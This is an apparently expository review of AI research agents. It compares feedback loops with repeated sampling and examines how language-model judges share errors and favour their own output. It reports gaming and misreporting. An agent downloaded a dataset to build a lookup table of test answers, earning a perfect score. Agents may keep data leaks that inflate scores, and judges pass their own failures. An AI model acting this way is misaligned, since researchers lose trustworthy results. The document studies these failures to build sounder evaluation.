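An agent that wins in 4 of 16 runs has a 25% chance of winning with one attempt and a 96% chance with eight. The 96% figure counts a success if any of the eight attempts wins, so it assumes that someone can tell which one to submit. In practice, the agent has to choose by its own validation score. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing by the hidden test score instead would have added 9 to 13 percentage points to its agents' medal rate.

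Each of these attempts was a search lasting up to 24 hours, so the experiment compares one loop with eight and provides little evidence about single-shot generation. Running one search for longer helped less than making separate attempts. The older model GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of contests with 24 hours, 11.8% with 100 hours and 17.0% with six separate attempts. However, the six attempts used more compute in total, and the best one was chosen after the results were known.

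### Taking the feedback away

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues at Meta (2026) did the most detailed test of feedback so far in *AIRA2*. They ran their agent three times on each of 30 MLE-bench contests, for 72 hours on eight GPUs, with Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro as the language model. They measured percentile rank, roughly the percentage of human competitors that the submission would have beaten. A submission ranked $R$ among $N$ entries gets $100\,(N-R)/(N-1)$.

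The full system is an evolutionary loop. Whenever a GPU becomes free, the system picks a parent program and gives it to an agent to improve, or in 15% of cases picks two parents for the agent to combine. A program's chance of selection falls steeply with its rank by score. In a population of ten, the system picks the best program about 45% of the time, the runner-up 27%, and the bottom five together 2%. The agent can run code, read error messages and try small experiments before it submits a program for scoring.

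For the comparison, Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed the parent solutions, so eight agents, again with one GPU each, wrote every solution from scratch. After each submission, an agent started again with no memory of what it had tried. The best-scoring solution was selected. The table also includes the loop on a single GPU and a version whose agents scored their own work. Each ± is one standard error.

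| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop, 8 GPUs | 59.9 ± 3.6 | 71.8 ± 3.5 | 76.0 ± 3.4 |
| Independent attempts, 8 GPUs | 54.7 ± 3.6 | 64.0 ± 3.5 | 65.2 ± 3.5 |
| Full loop, 1 GPU | 41.3 ± 3.9 | 56.8 ± 3.8 | 63.5 ± 3.8 |
| Loop with self-reported scores, 8 GPUs | 43.4 ± 3.8 | 56.8 ± 4.2 | 56.3 ± 4.3 |

The loop led sampling by 7.8 points at 24 hours and by 10.8 at 72. If the two sets of runs were independent, those leads would be about 1.6 and 2.2 standard errors, so the evidence at 24 hours would be weak. But both versions faced the same contests, and the standard errors mostly reflect how much those contests differ in difficulty (at 24 hours, the full loop averaged 5 on one contest and 100 on several others). Comparing the two versions contest by contest would remove that variation and should give a more precise estimate. A smaller concern is that the sampler's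 published medal rates are consistent with 85 runs rather than 90, so a few runs may be missing, which could shift its average by a few points.

A better language model makes a difference of similar size. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues put Gemini 3.1 into the same system, it scored 81.5 at 24 hours, a gain of 9.7 points, and 83.1 at 72 hours, a gain of 7.1. A loop with a new model could therefore outscore repeated sampling with an old one even if feedback had no effect.

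### Why sampling levels off

Repeated sampling gained only 1.2 points between 24 and 72 hours because every attempt draws from the same distribution. If the quality of the attempts follows a bell curve, the best of 30 lies on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 90 about 2.5, so tripling the number of attempts improves the best result by less than half a standard deviation. A loop can shift the whole distribution, because later attempts start from better code.

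After 72 hours, the loop on one GPU had nearly caught up with independent attempts run on eight GPUs. It had used an eighth of the compute and was still improving.

One contest, on predicting magnetic interactions between pairs of atoms, shows how feedback from an earlier attempt can help a later one. An agent added a second prediction task to a network that was already doing well, and the score fell. A greedy loop would have discarded the change. The next agent read the training log and saw that training had used 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed, with the error still falling. It trained a larger model for longer and reached a bronze-medal score. A further step added a data-preparation method from a much weaker program in the population, and the resulting program reached silver and then gold. Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and the three runs on this contest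 varied widely, so it doesn't show how often feedback helps.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also compared feedback within an attempt to feedback between attempts. They replaced the interactive agent at each step of the loop with a single call to the language model. This lowered the score by only 3.2 points at 24 hours and 2.3 at 72. The single-call loop ended at 73.7, well above the 65.2 of independent agents that could debug their own code. The researchers attribute this to the loop passing program output and error messages from one step to the next, which provides the same kind of feedback an interactive agent gets, but more slowly.

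More GPUs helped the loop too, with diminishing returns. Four GPUs did as well as eight, within the error. A formula fitted to runs with one, two, four and eight agents describes the pattern closely:

$$P = 100\,\frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = 0.973 \,\log_{10}(2.631\,t+1)\,\log_{10}(4.854\,N+1),$$

where $P$ is the percentile rank, $N$ the number of agents and $t$ the time in hours. For a budget of 72 GPU-hours, it predicts about 63 for one agent working for three days and about 68 for six agents working for twelve hours. So some breadth is worth having as long as the agents share what they find. Hambardzumyan and colleagues limit this claim to their own design.

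### Hiding the score from the agent

Every version in the table except the last used what Hambardzumyan and colleagues call hidden consistent evaluation. It works as follows:

1. Before the search begins, a program splits the labelled data at random, once, into 80% for training, 10% for search and 10% for the final choice. Every candidate in every run faces the same split.
2. The agents see the labels of the training part only.
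3. When an agent submits a solution, a separate program runs it in a fresh environment and scores it on the search part. The agent learns the score but never the labels.
4. These scores decide which programs become parents.
5. When time runs out, the system chooses its final submission by the scores on the part reserved for that choice, which played no role in the search.
6. The contest's test data then give the result.

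In the version without this protocol, the agents made their own validation splits and reported their own scores, as in most earlier systems. This version's percentile rank was 15.0 points lower at 24 hours and 19.7 points lower at 72 hours, and it did not improve in the last two days. Removing trustworthy scoring lowered percentile rank about twice as much as removing the feedback between attempts. Independent attempts with trustworthy scores had a higher percentile rank than the full loop with self-reported scores, though the two won medals about equally often.

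The losses from self-reported scores probably came from runs that went badly wrong, because after 24 hours the loop using those scores had gold medals in 30.7% of runs, almost the same as the full system's 32.2%. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe one way this happens. In a contest to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, an agent stored the correct answers as words, while its scoring call required the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The software library found no matches and returned an error of exactly zero for any predictions. A loop that relied on this perfect score would treat the program as its best candidate for the rest of the run.

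The same bug can affect independent attempts when someone picks the winner. Hambardzumyan and colleagues did not test independent attempts with self-reported scores, so we don't know whether bad scoring hurts a loop more than it does a sampler. That seems likely, because a loop builds its later attempts on the false winner, whereas someone who checks a sampler's results at the end can still discard it.

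### Noise or memorization?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that earlier agents often got worse when they ran for longer because their scores were unreliable, not because of overfitting, as researchers had thought. They reproduced the decline with self-reported scores, then showed that it vanished under the hidden protocol. They also tested for overfitting directly. If the agents had been fitting quirks of the search data, a winner chosen on those data should have done increasingly badly on the test data as the search went on, and a winner chosen on the reserved data should have done better. Instead, test results kept rising with both selection methods, and the difference between them was marginal.

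This is good evidence against memorization of the search data but weaker evidence for noise in the ordinary sense, because the protocol fixes the split, hides the labels and removes the scoring code from the agents' control all at once. Hambardzumyan and colleagues separately tested only the use of reserved data for the final choice, which made little difference. Lucky splits, scoring bugs and score gaming all remain possible causes of the earlier decline.

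A gap like the 9 to 13 points in medal rate that Toledo and colleagues measured would appear even without overfitting, because a noisy validation score often picks the wrong candidate, and picking by test score also selects candidates that were lucky on the test data. Even with hidden evaluation, choosing by test score would have gained the Meta system about 4 percentile points at 24 hours. The two gaps can't be subtracted because medal rates and percentile ranks are different scales. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' paper shares several lead authors with Toledo and colleagues' paper, so this is partly a team revising its own overfitting explanation. Their result fits the finding of Bertran and colleagues that agents shown their exact validation scores hardly overfitted. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that true overfitting may yet appear as agents get more compute.

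Even when labels are hidden, the answers may be available somewhere else. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks taken from recent research, the same system beat the best published result on 11. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues read the code by hand, they judged only six of those 11 results to be clean. On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset from the internet, extracted the answers to the test questions and built a lookup table. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a previous best of 0.78.

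### Simple methods that keep up

Gideoni and colleagues question whether elaborate search is worthwhile. They compared evolutionary systems with two methods that each fit in one file of code. The first, independent random sampling, is the same as best-of-$k$ sampling. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, generates a batch of programs, picks a few at random from those that ran without crashing, and puts them into the prompt for the next batch. In the mathematics tests, the prompt also included the chosen programs' scores. The selection does not favour better programs, but the language model's prompt includes earlier attempts, so by this report's definitions the method is closer to a simple loop than to best-of-$k$ sampling.

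On nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 each, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and the sequential method did so on six. How the experimenters posed the problem made far more difference than which method they used. For one inequality, all the search methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. On ten optimization puzzles, with 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

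In a third test, the searches looked for a procedure that solves competition mathematics problems by making several calls to a small language model. They scored each candidate on 90 answers (30 questions, each asked three times), and every search ended with a procedure that lost more than ten points of accuracy on the next year's questions. When Gideoni and colleagues measured the chosen procedures again with more repetitions, evolution and independent sampling were indistinguishable. Both were worse than a procedure a person could write in a minute: ask the question ten times and take the most common answer. The searches in this test had mostly chosen procedures that scored well by luck, as selection bias predicts. Rescoring the top 20% of candidates with more repetitions allowed independent sampling to find a procedure about as good as the handwritten one.

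The fourth test is the closest to machine-learning research, and its results look different. On ten Kaggle contests, with 24 hours for each, independent sampling matched or beat AIDE on only two, while the sequential method did so on six. Programs written in a single shot almost never ran because the contest descriptions left out details of the data, so Gideoni and colleagues had to let both simple methods debug their code. The evidence is thin, with one score per contest and no estimate of the spread, but it agrees with the Meta result. When building a working machine-learning system, seeing earlier attempts helps, and an elaborate procedure for choosing among them may add little.

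*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared procedures under stricter controls. It gave six agents the same language model (GPT-5.4), the same code editor and 100 experiments on each of 18 research tasks, such as making an image classifier robust or reducing what a model leaks about its training data. It ran each agent three times on each task. The score is the improvement over a published baseline as a fraction of the metric's full range, so raising accuracy from 60% to 70% counts as 0.10.

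The second AI Scientist, a four-stage tree search with a running journal, averaged 0.193. Karpathy's greedy autoresearch, the simplest strategy of the six, averaged 0.192. AIDE averaged 0.178 and the evolutionary OpenEvolve 0.151. The first AI Scientist, which lists its ideas at the start and passes nothing from one idea to the next, tied for last place at 0.132 with a sophisticated tree search that does use feedback. Its low score therefore does not clearly show that feedback helps.

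These averages depend heavily on a few tasks. Autoresearch's entire lead over OpenEvolve comes from two of the 18 tasks, one on privacy and one on learning tasks in sequence. Giving every agent the same editor also removed parts that some agents were built around, which may have held back the more complicated agents.

Zou and colleagues explain the near-tie by how often small edits help. A greedy loop improves quickly when many small edits raise the score, but it gets stuck when most edits fail and progress needs a different approach. In that case, a search with several open branches does better. They built an agent that works greedily until the score has stopped improving for a set number of experiments and then branches out from its best candidates, and it averaged 0.208. When they sorted the tasks by how often edits had helped, plain autoresearch ranked first of seven on the easy-to-improve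 tasks and sixth on the others. The explanation is plausible, but they tested the new agent on the same 18 tasks they had drawn the idea from, and its lead of about 0.015 is small.

Findings about the value of varied ideas can change quickly. *FML-bench* (2025), an earlier version of the benchmark with eight tasks, found that agents with more diverse ideas did better. In the 2026 version, neither the number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried nor the number of tokens it used was related to its final score. Agents tended to finish higher if they improved on the baseline early or moved far from the original code in a consistent direction.

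### What the extra experiments find

A higher score doesn't show what kind of change produced it. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, the study of 10,469 experiments on dashcam video, attributes most of the differences between its results to architecture. Each model combined a backbone (an existing vision model that turns video frames into numbers) with an encoder that tracks those numbers over time. Across 838 experiments run after humans had fixed the known bugs, differences between combinations of backbone and encoder accounted for 94% of the variation in scores. The other 6% was within combinations.

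The 94% figure depends on which combinations the agents happened to try and how often. It falls to 50% when each combination contributes the same number of experiments. Nearly all of the effect comes from the backbone. Among experiments with the best backbone, a video model called V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variation. So the important discovery was largely a good choice among six listed backbones. The agents occasionally went beyond the list, for instance by joining three backbones together, and the best of those models ranked tenth.

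Random search over the same options was a fairly strong baseline. After 50 experiments, the agents had reached an average precision of 0.985 (1 would be perfect) and random search 0.965, and the best random results also all used V-JEPA 2. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 0.9245 that the study reports as its best result overall. Even if they are correct, they don't show whether the agents' advantage came from feedback or from prior knowledge, since a language model can choose a video model for a video task before seeing any scores. Having the same language models propose configurations without seeing any results would have tested this.

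The bugs are more informative than the comparison. For most of the project, the evaluation code loaded the wrong data split, so it scored 8,730 experiments on a contaminated test set. The code also ignored the loss functions and pooling methods that the agents kept proposing. As people found and fixed four such faults over three days, the best score rose from 0.848 to 0.9245. The agents could read the leaderboard and the crash reports, but the ignored settings caused no crashes to report.

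In *DAGLoop*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to give a loop better information than one score per candidate. A candidate usually contains several changes, and its score doesn't show which of them helped. Testing each change alone can also mislead. Suppose one change builds a new representation of the data and another adds a training objective that uses it. The representation may not improve the score by itself, and the objective can't work without it, so a loop that tests them separately would reject both.

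Before any test, DAGLoop has the language model write down what each change should achieve and which other changes it needs. It then runs each experiment against a control that already contains those prerequisites. For the pair above, it would check that the representation has the property the objective needs, then compare the two changes combined against the representation alone. In one task, which involved matching rows between two database tables, the first change was a new table layout, and DAGLoop checked only that it worked correctly. The program still took 74.8 seconds with the new layout, but a second change that relied on that layout cut the time to 0.04 seconds.

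DAGLoop averaged 0.646 on 36 tasks, most of which involved making programs faster. A standard coding agent with the same language model averaged 0.583. Two tasks on which the standard agent scored almost nothing account for about three-quarters of that gap. Wang and colleagues switched off the agents' time limits, so the comparison doesn't control for compute. The gap was larger, between 0.09 and 0.12, with three other model settings.

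The test on six tasks bears more directly on feedback. The full system averaged 0.537, compared with 0.491 when it received only the score of each complete candidate and 0.500 when it tested every change alone. It came first on all six tasks, though with only two runs per version. A program's running time is a fairly clean measurement, and the speed-ups were often huge. In model training, however, two runs of the same code can differ by more than the effect of a change, so each of DAGLoop's small experiments would need several seeds and correspondingly more compute.

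### When a loop beats sampling

A loop has the clearest advantage when good solutions consist of parts that build on one another and no single attempt is likely to get them all right, as in Kaggle contests. For many of the mathematical problems, though, one well-written program could contain the whole answer, and independent sampling did nearly as well as evolution on the same budget.

The loop also needs time for many rounds. After three hours the Meta loop led sampling by 5.2 points, about one standard error, and the lead had doubled by the third day. Sampling is nearly as good for someone with many processors and one evening, but a loop is the better choice for someone with few processors and a week to spare. A greedy loop is a reasonable start as long as it can branch out when progress stops.

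The most important requirement for a loop is an accurate score, because each round builds on what the last one selected. The score must be external, computed on fixed data, and have less noise than the gains the loop is meant to find. All the comparisons here had such a score, at least for the final result. A loop guided by a language model's own preferences has no such score, so its advantage depends on whether the model can recognize its own mistakes.

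## Tests of whether AI evaluators share the errors of the models they grade

Suppose an agent rescales its data before splitting off the test set, which leaks a little information about the test examples into training. A language-model judge reads the code and approves the result.

An AI judge may approve an experiment whose code contains a data leak for several reasons. The judge may be inaccurate and miss such leaks regardless of who wrote the code, in which case a better judge would help. It may show self-preference, and would have rejected the same leak in another model's code. Or the agent may have kept the leak because it raised the score, a form of score gaming that would work on any judge that trusts the score.

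A blind spot shared by an agent and its judge comes from something they have in common, such as training on tutorials that rescale the data before splitting it into training and test sets. The judge's record on other flaws is then a poor predictor of how well it will check this agent, and replacing the judge helps only if the new one did not learn the same mistake.

A judge can also miss a flaw because it hasn't seen the evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that read three passages about building costs and answered that they did not give the price of adding a second floor. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed to one that gave a price range.

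On a benchmark of such claims, seeing the source raised the judges' balanced accuracy from under 59% to over 77% (guessing scores 50%). The choice of judge changed accuracy by only about two points, although the most expensive judge cost 17 times as much as the cheapest. It therefore makes sense to check that the judge had the code and the logs before attributing a missed bug to a shared blind spot.

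### The arithmetic of missed flaws

Let $f$ be the share of results that are flawed, $m$ the share of flawed results that the evaluator wrongly accepts, and $a$ the share of sound results that it accepts. The flawed share of everything it accepts is

$$\frac{fm}{fm + (1-f)a}.$$

If 30% of results are flawed and the evaluator accepts 95% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones, 8% of the results it accepts are flawed. If shared errors lead it to accept 60% of the flawed ones, that share rises to 21%. This change is hard to see from outside because the evaluator's overall acceptance rate rises only from about 73% to 85%.

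A second evaluator helps only as far as it misses different flaws. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two evaluators both accept a false claim as

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. With two miss rates of 20%, the joint rate is 4% if the misses are independent and 20% if they are identical. The table applies this to a rule that accepts a result only when both evaluators do, and assumes that their mistakes on sound results are independent.

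| Evaluators | Flawed share of accepted results, if 30% of all results are flawed | If 95% are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| One, missing 20% of flaws | 8% | 80% |
| One, missing 60% of flaws | 21% | 92% |
| Two, missing 20% each, independently | 2% | 46% |
| Two, missing 20% each, correlation 0.3 | 4% | 65% |
| Two, missing the same 20% | 9% | 81% |

In the last row, the second evaluator makes things slightly worse because it catches no extra flaws and rejects some sound results. The right-hand column describes a hard task on which almost every attempt fails. Even an evaluator that catches 80% of flaws accepts mostly flawed work on this task. It would have to miss fewer than 0.6% of flaws to bring the flawed share of accepted work below 10%.

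### Retrying until something passes

On the hard task, a single evaluator with a 20% miss rate accepts about one attempt in four, so an agent that keeps trying will soon have a result accepted. Retrying raises the chance of ending up with a sound accepted result from about 5% to 20%, but it also raises the chance of ending up with a flawed one from 19% to 80%.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested the hope, then held by many researchers, that repeated sampling would let weak models match strong ones. They had models write solutions to short programming problems, accepted any program that passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, and then ran a much larger set of hidden tests. The weaker the model, the more of its accepted programs failed. For some models, the accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt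 by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could bring those models up to its level.

They also looked at what happens when each wrong program does harm. Even with free computing, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for a weak model it could be zero if a bug did more harm than a correct program did good. This is because the problems that need many attempts are usually the hard ones. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are like the left-hand column of the table and half like the right-hand one. With one attempt per task and the 20% evaluator, 26% of accepted results are flawed. If the agent retries every task until something passes, 44% are flawed. The models in this experiment are long out of date, but the argument applies to any model unless the evaluator never accepts a wrong answer, as with programs that check formal proofs.

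An evaluator's errors can do more harm in a research loop, because its comments also steer the next attempt. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers to prompts that came with checkable constraints. The model met 84% of the constraints at first, but only 70% after revising on the advice of a judge that had not seen the task. It met 87% when told to revise without advice, and 90% when given a correct list of its failures. Few real judges know as little as the one that had not seen the task, but advice from a judge that saw the user's request and not the constraints lowered the score nearly as much. In arithmetic, the loss was within the noise.

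### How alike are two models' mistakes?

Most measurements of shared error use multiple-choice questions, because the experimenter can see which wrong answer each model picked. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random picks among the wrong options would agree 33% of the time. Among 349 models on a set of questions with mostly ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

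Some of this agreement must come from the questions, since a convincing wrong option can mislead any model. But models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

The researchers then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. A wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake, so the judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated stronger models by marking correct answers wrong. The overrating came from shared errors rather than favouritism, because the grading was a mechanical comparison of answers. In a research loop, a judge of this kind would also penalize a generator for correct results that the judge could not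 produce itself.

Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two good models agree mostly by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}.$$

The observed agreement $c_{obs}$ is the chance that the two models give the same answer, if each picks an option according to the probabilities it assigns. The expected agreement $c_{exp}$ is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models put average probabilities $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ on the correct option, and every question has $n$ options,

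$$c_{exp} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}.$$

The first term covers cases where both are right, and the other covers cases where both happen to pick the same wrong option.

Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and are always certain, would agree on $0.64 + 0.04/3 \approx 65\%$ of questions if they were independent. If they are instead both right on 72% and give the same wrong answer on 8%, they agree on 80%, and CAPA is $(0.80 - 0.653)/(1 - 0.653) \approx 0.42$. A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show, and 1 means identical answers. Unlike an older measure called error consistency, CAPA doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement.

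Goel and colleagues computed CAPA between nine judges and 39 other models. The judges then marked the other models' free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B correct 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, however, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

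Goel and colleagues found that the link between similarity and marks remained after they allowed for the models' accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. But the accuracy figures came from the multiple-choice version, so they may not exactly describe the free-text answers. Goel and colleagues call the effect affinity bias, after interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. Kim and colleagues' answer-key experiment suggests a simpler mechanism, in which a judge that relies on its own knowledge accepts any answer that repeats its own mistake.

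Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the trend. More capable judges can still let fewer flaws through, because each misses fewer. For example, two evaluators that each miss 20% of flaws with a correlation of 0.26 jointly miss about 8%. If better models cut the miss rates to 10% and the correlation rose to 0.5, they would jointly miss 5.5%. But each evaluator would also miss more than half of the flaws the other missed, up from about 40%.

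### Does a judge from another company help?

Gorbett and colleagues tested the usual remedy of taking the second evaluator from a different model family. They had 15 open-weight models from five families judge fixed true-or-false claims. They based most of their analysis on probes rather than the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers that read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true.

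With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation was also lower across families, but the share of false claims that both accepted was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% within families. This was partly because two of the families contributed only one model each, and both models were rather inaccurate. In the example where two evaluators each accept 20% of flawed results and 30% of all results are flawed, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut the flawed share of accepted results from 4.4% to 3.7%.

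Individual pairs of models jointly accepted from 0.5% to 29% of false claims. Choosing a pair by measurement therefore matters far more than choosing models from different companies. A second evaluator still doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught, because disagreement between two probes exposed only about two-fifths of the more accurate probe's errors.

Measuring shared errors normally requires claims with known answers, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without them. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. A research team could do the same with "the new model is more accurate than the old one" and its reverse. In the models' written answers, the method detected between 30% and 78% of shared errors,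 depending on the dataset, after correction for a tendency to answer yes. It misses errors when both models accept the same false claim and reject its opposite.

Larger panels run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation $\bar\phi$, they carry as much information as

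$$n_{eff} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

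The same pattern appears in other fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. By Kohli's formula, the three models together are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters. More sophisticated ways of combining votes helped very little in Kohli's work. One reason, given in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), is that scores alone cannot reveal an error that every judge endorses.

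Some of these shared errors may reflect disagreement about the right answer. Kohli's answer key is the majority opinion of 100 people, and he deliberately included many items on which they disagreed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge model. The paper lists shared training, overly literal reading, unwritten grading conventions and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, but its data can't show which are responsible. Whether an evaluation script has a bug is much less open to interpretation than the right answer to most of these items.

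### The dispute over self-preference

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models favoured their own news summaries, and that this preference was associated with an ability to recognize them. A model that writes better summaries should prefer its own, so a preference in early tests of this kind was not necessarily bias. Later researchers therefore counted only cases where the judge's own answer was worse.

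Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which of two answers is right, and will then often choose its own by chance. They re-ran four earlier studies with a control. Wherever a judge had to compare its own wrong answer with a better one, they replaced the judge's answer with a wrong answer from a third model and measured how often the judge chose that. They counted as self-preference only how much more often the judge chose its own wrong answer than the replacement.

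Across 37,448 comparisons, evaluator uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured effect, and about half of the earlier results lost their statistical significance. The share varied widely. Some judges chose other models' wrong answers more often than their own, so the control explained more than 100% of their apparent bias. Capping those cases at 100% lowers the average only to about 85%. By contrast, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers to general-knowledge questions 62% of the time, 19 percentage points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers.

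The other 43 points are also a problem for anyone running a research loop, because a judge that accepts a flawed result out of uncertainty has still accepted it. The control changes the explanation for these errors, and therefore how to fix them, but not the number of flaws that get through.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found self-preference even on criteria that a program can check, such as whether a reply avoids commas or whether code passes a given test. The study looked only at criteria that an output had failed, and compared how often a judge passed its own failures with how often it passed those of unrelated models. On the code tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed its own failures 1.8 times as often, and GPT-5 20 times as often. GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it rarely passed other models' failures, as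 97% of all its verdicts were correct. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, the effect was much weaker, and statistically clear for only two of the 12 judges.

Strong models tend to fail on hard problems, which are also hard to judge. To account for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how often the 12 judges got them wrong. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. The ratio for gpt-oss-120b, a smaller OpenAI model, was 6.0 overall but 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain much of that model's bias. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference on the instruction tasks but did not eliminate it.

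The two studies conflict less than they appear to. A model that misreads a programming problem will write code that contains the misreading, and will later predict that the code passes. Pombal and colleagues' ratio counts this as self-preference, but the model could equally be repeating its original mistake. Roytburg and colleagues' control should remove some of this effect, because wrong answers to the same question will often contain the same mistake. The studies also tested different models. Pombal and colleagues included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, while Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested older models. The larger models in Roytburg and colleagues' sample still tended to show a real bias.

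Laurito and colleagues showed in 2025 that language models, when choosing between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film, prefer the model-written one. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed their data, in which five models judged text from all five. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. But a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than the text's general appeal and the judge's general habits would predict, which is within the margin of error.

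Żatuchin estimates that the data would almost certainly have revealed a five-point premium, but the data can't rule out a three-point premium. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. If the result holds for newer models, using AI to review AI-written papers becomes harder, because choosing a judge from another company avoids self-preference but not preferences that all the judges share.

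### A model that ranks its own answers

None of this makes self-judgement useless. Choosing the better of two solutions is often easier than writing a good one, and Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL-EVOLVE*, built a search on that difference. One language model writes candidate solutions and also judges them in pairs. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the program discards the comparison unless both verdicts agree. A standard statistical model then turns the remaining verdicts into a quality estimate $\theta_i$ for each candidate, on the assumption that candidate $i$ beats candidate $j$ with probability

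$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

The program spends most of its comparisons on candidates that could still be the best. It then puts several leading candidates, with their estimated quality, into a prompt for improved versions.

The small 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model reached 94% accuracy this way on 150 multiple-choice mathematics problems, at least 20 percentage points higher than with any other method tested. Accuracy rose from 57% to 90% in the first ten rounds. The search did not have access to the correct answers. Using the same kind of pairwise judging to choose among independent attempts did no better than ordinary prompting with examples, so the gain came from building new attempts on the preferred ones.

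The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 solved 37.4% of 99 programming problems, over 12 percentage points (about a dozen problems) more than two other iterative methods. All the iterative methods could run each problem's few public tests, so they did not rely on the model's preferences alone. Best-of-$k$ sampling with pairwise judging was also strongly competitive.

The success is consistent with many of the model's misjudgements being random. Suppose it prefers a flawed solution to a sound one in 40% of independent comparisons. A majority of 101 comparisons would then favour the flawed solution only 2% of the time. But if a flaw is so persuasive that the model prefers the flawed solution 60% of the time, the same majority would favour it 98% of the time. Pooling verdicts therefore reduces the effect of random errors but makes systematic ones more likely to decide the result. Karlekar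 and colleagues likewise warn that their method will amplify a judge's consistent biases, such as a preference for confident answers.

### From questions with known answers to research results

Each of the mathematics problems has four possible answers, and a careful reader can usually find the mistake in the text of a wrong one. The flaw in a machine-learning result may instead lie in a data file, a default setting or failed runs that the write-up omits. Pairwise judging can't reveal evidence that neither candidate contains. The error correlations also don't transfer directly to research loops, since almost all of them come from short questions and fixed claims. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more strongly correlated when a model judges another model's output, as happens in a research loop.

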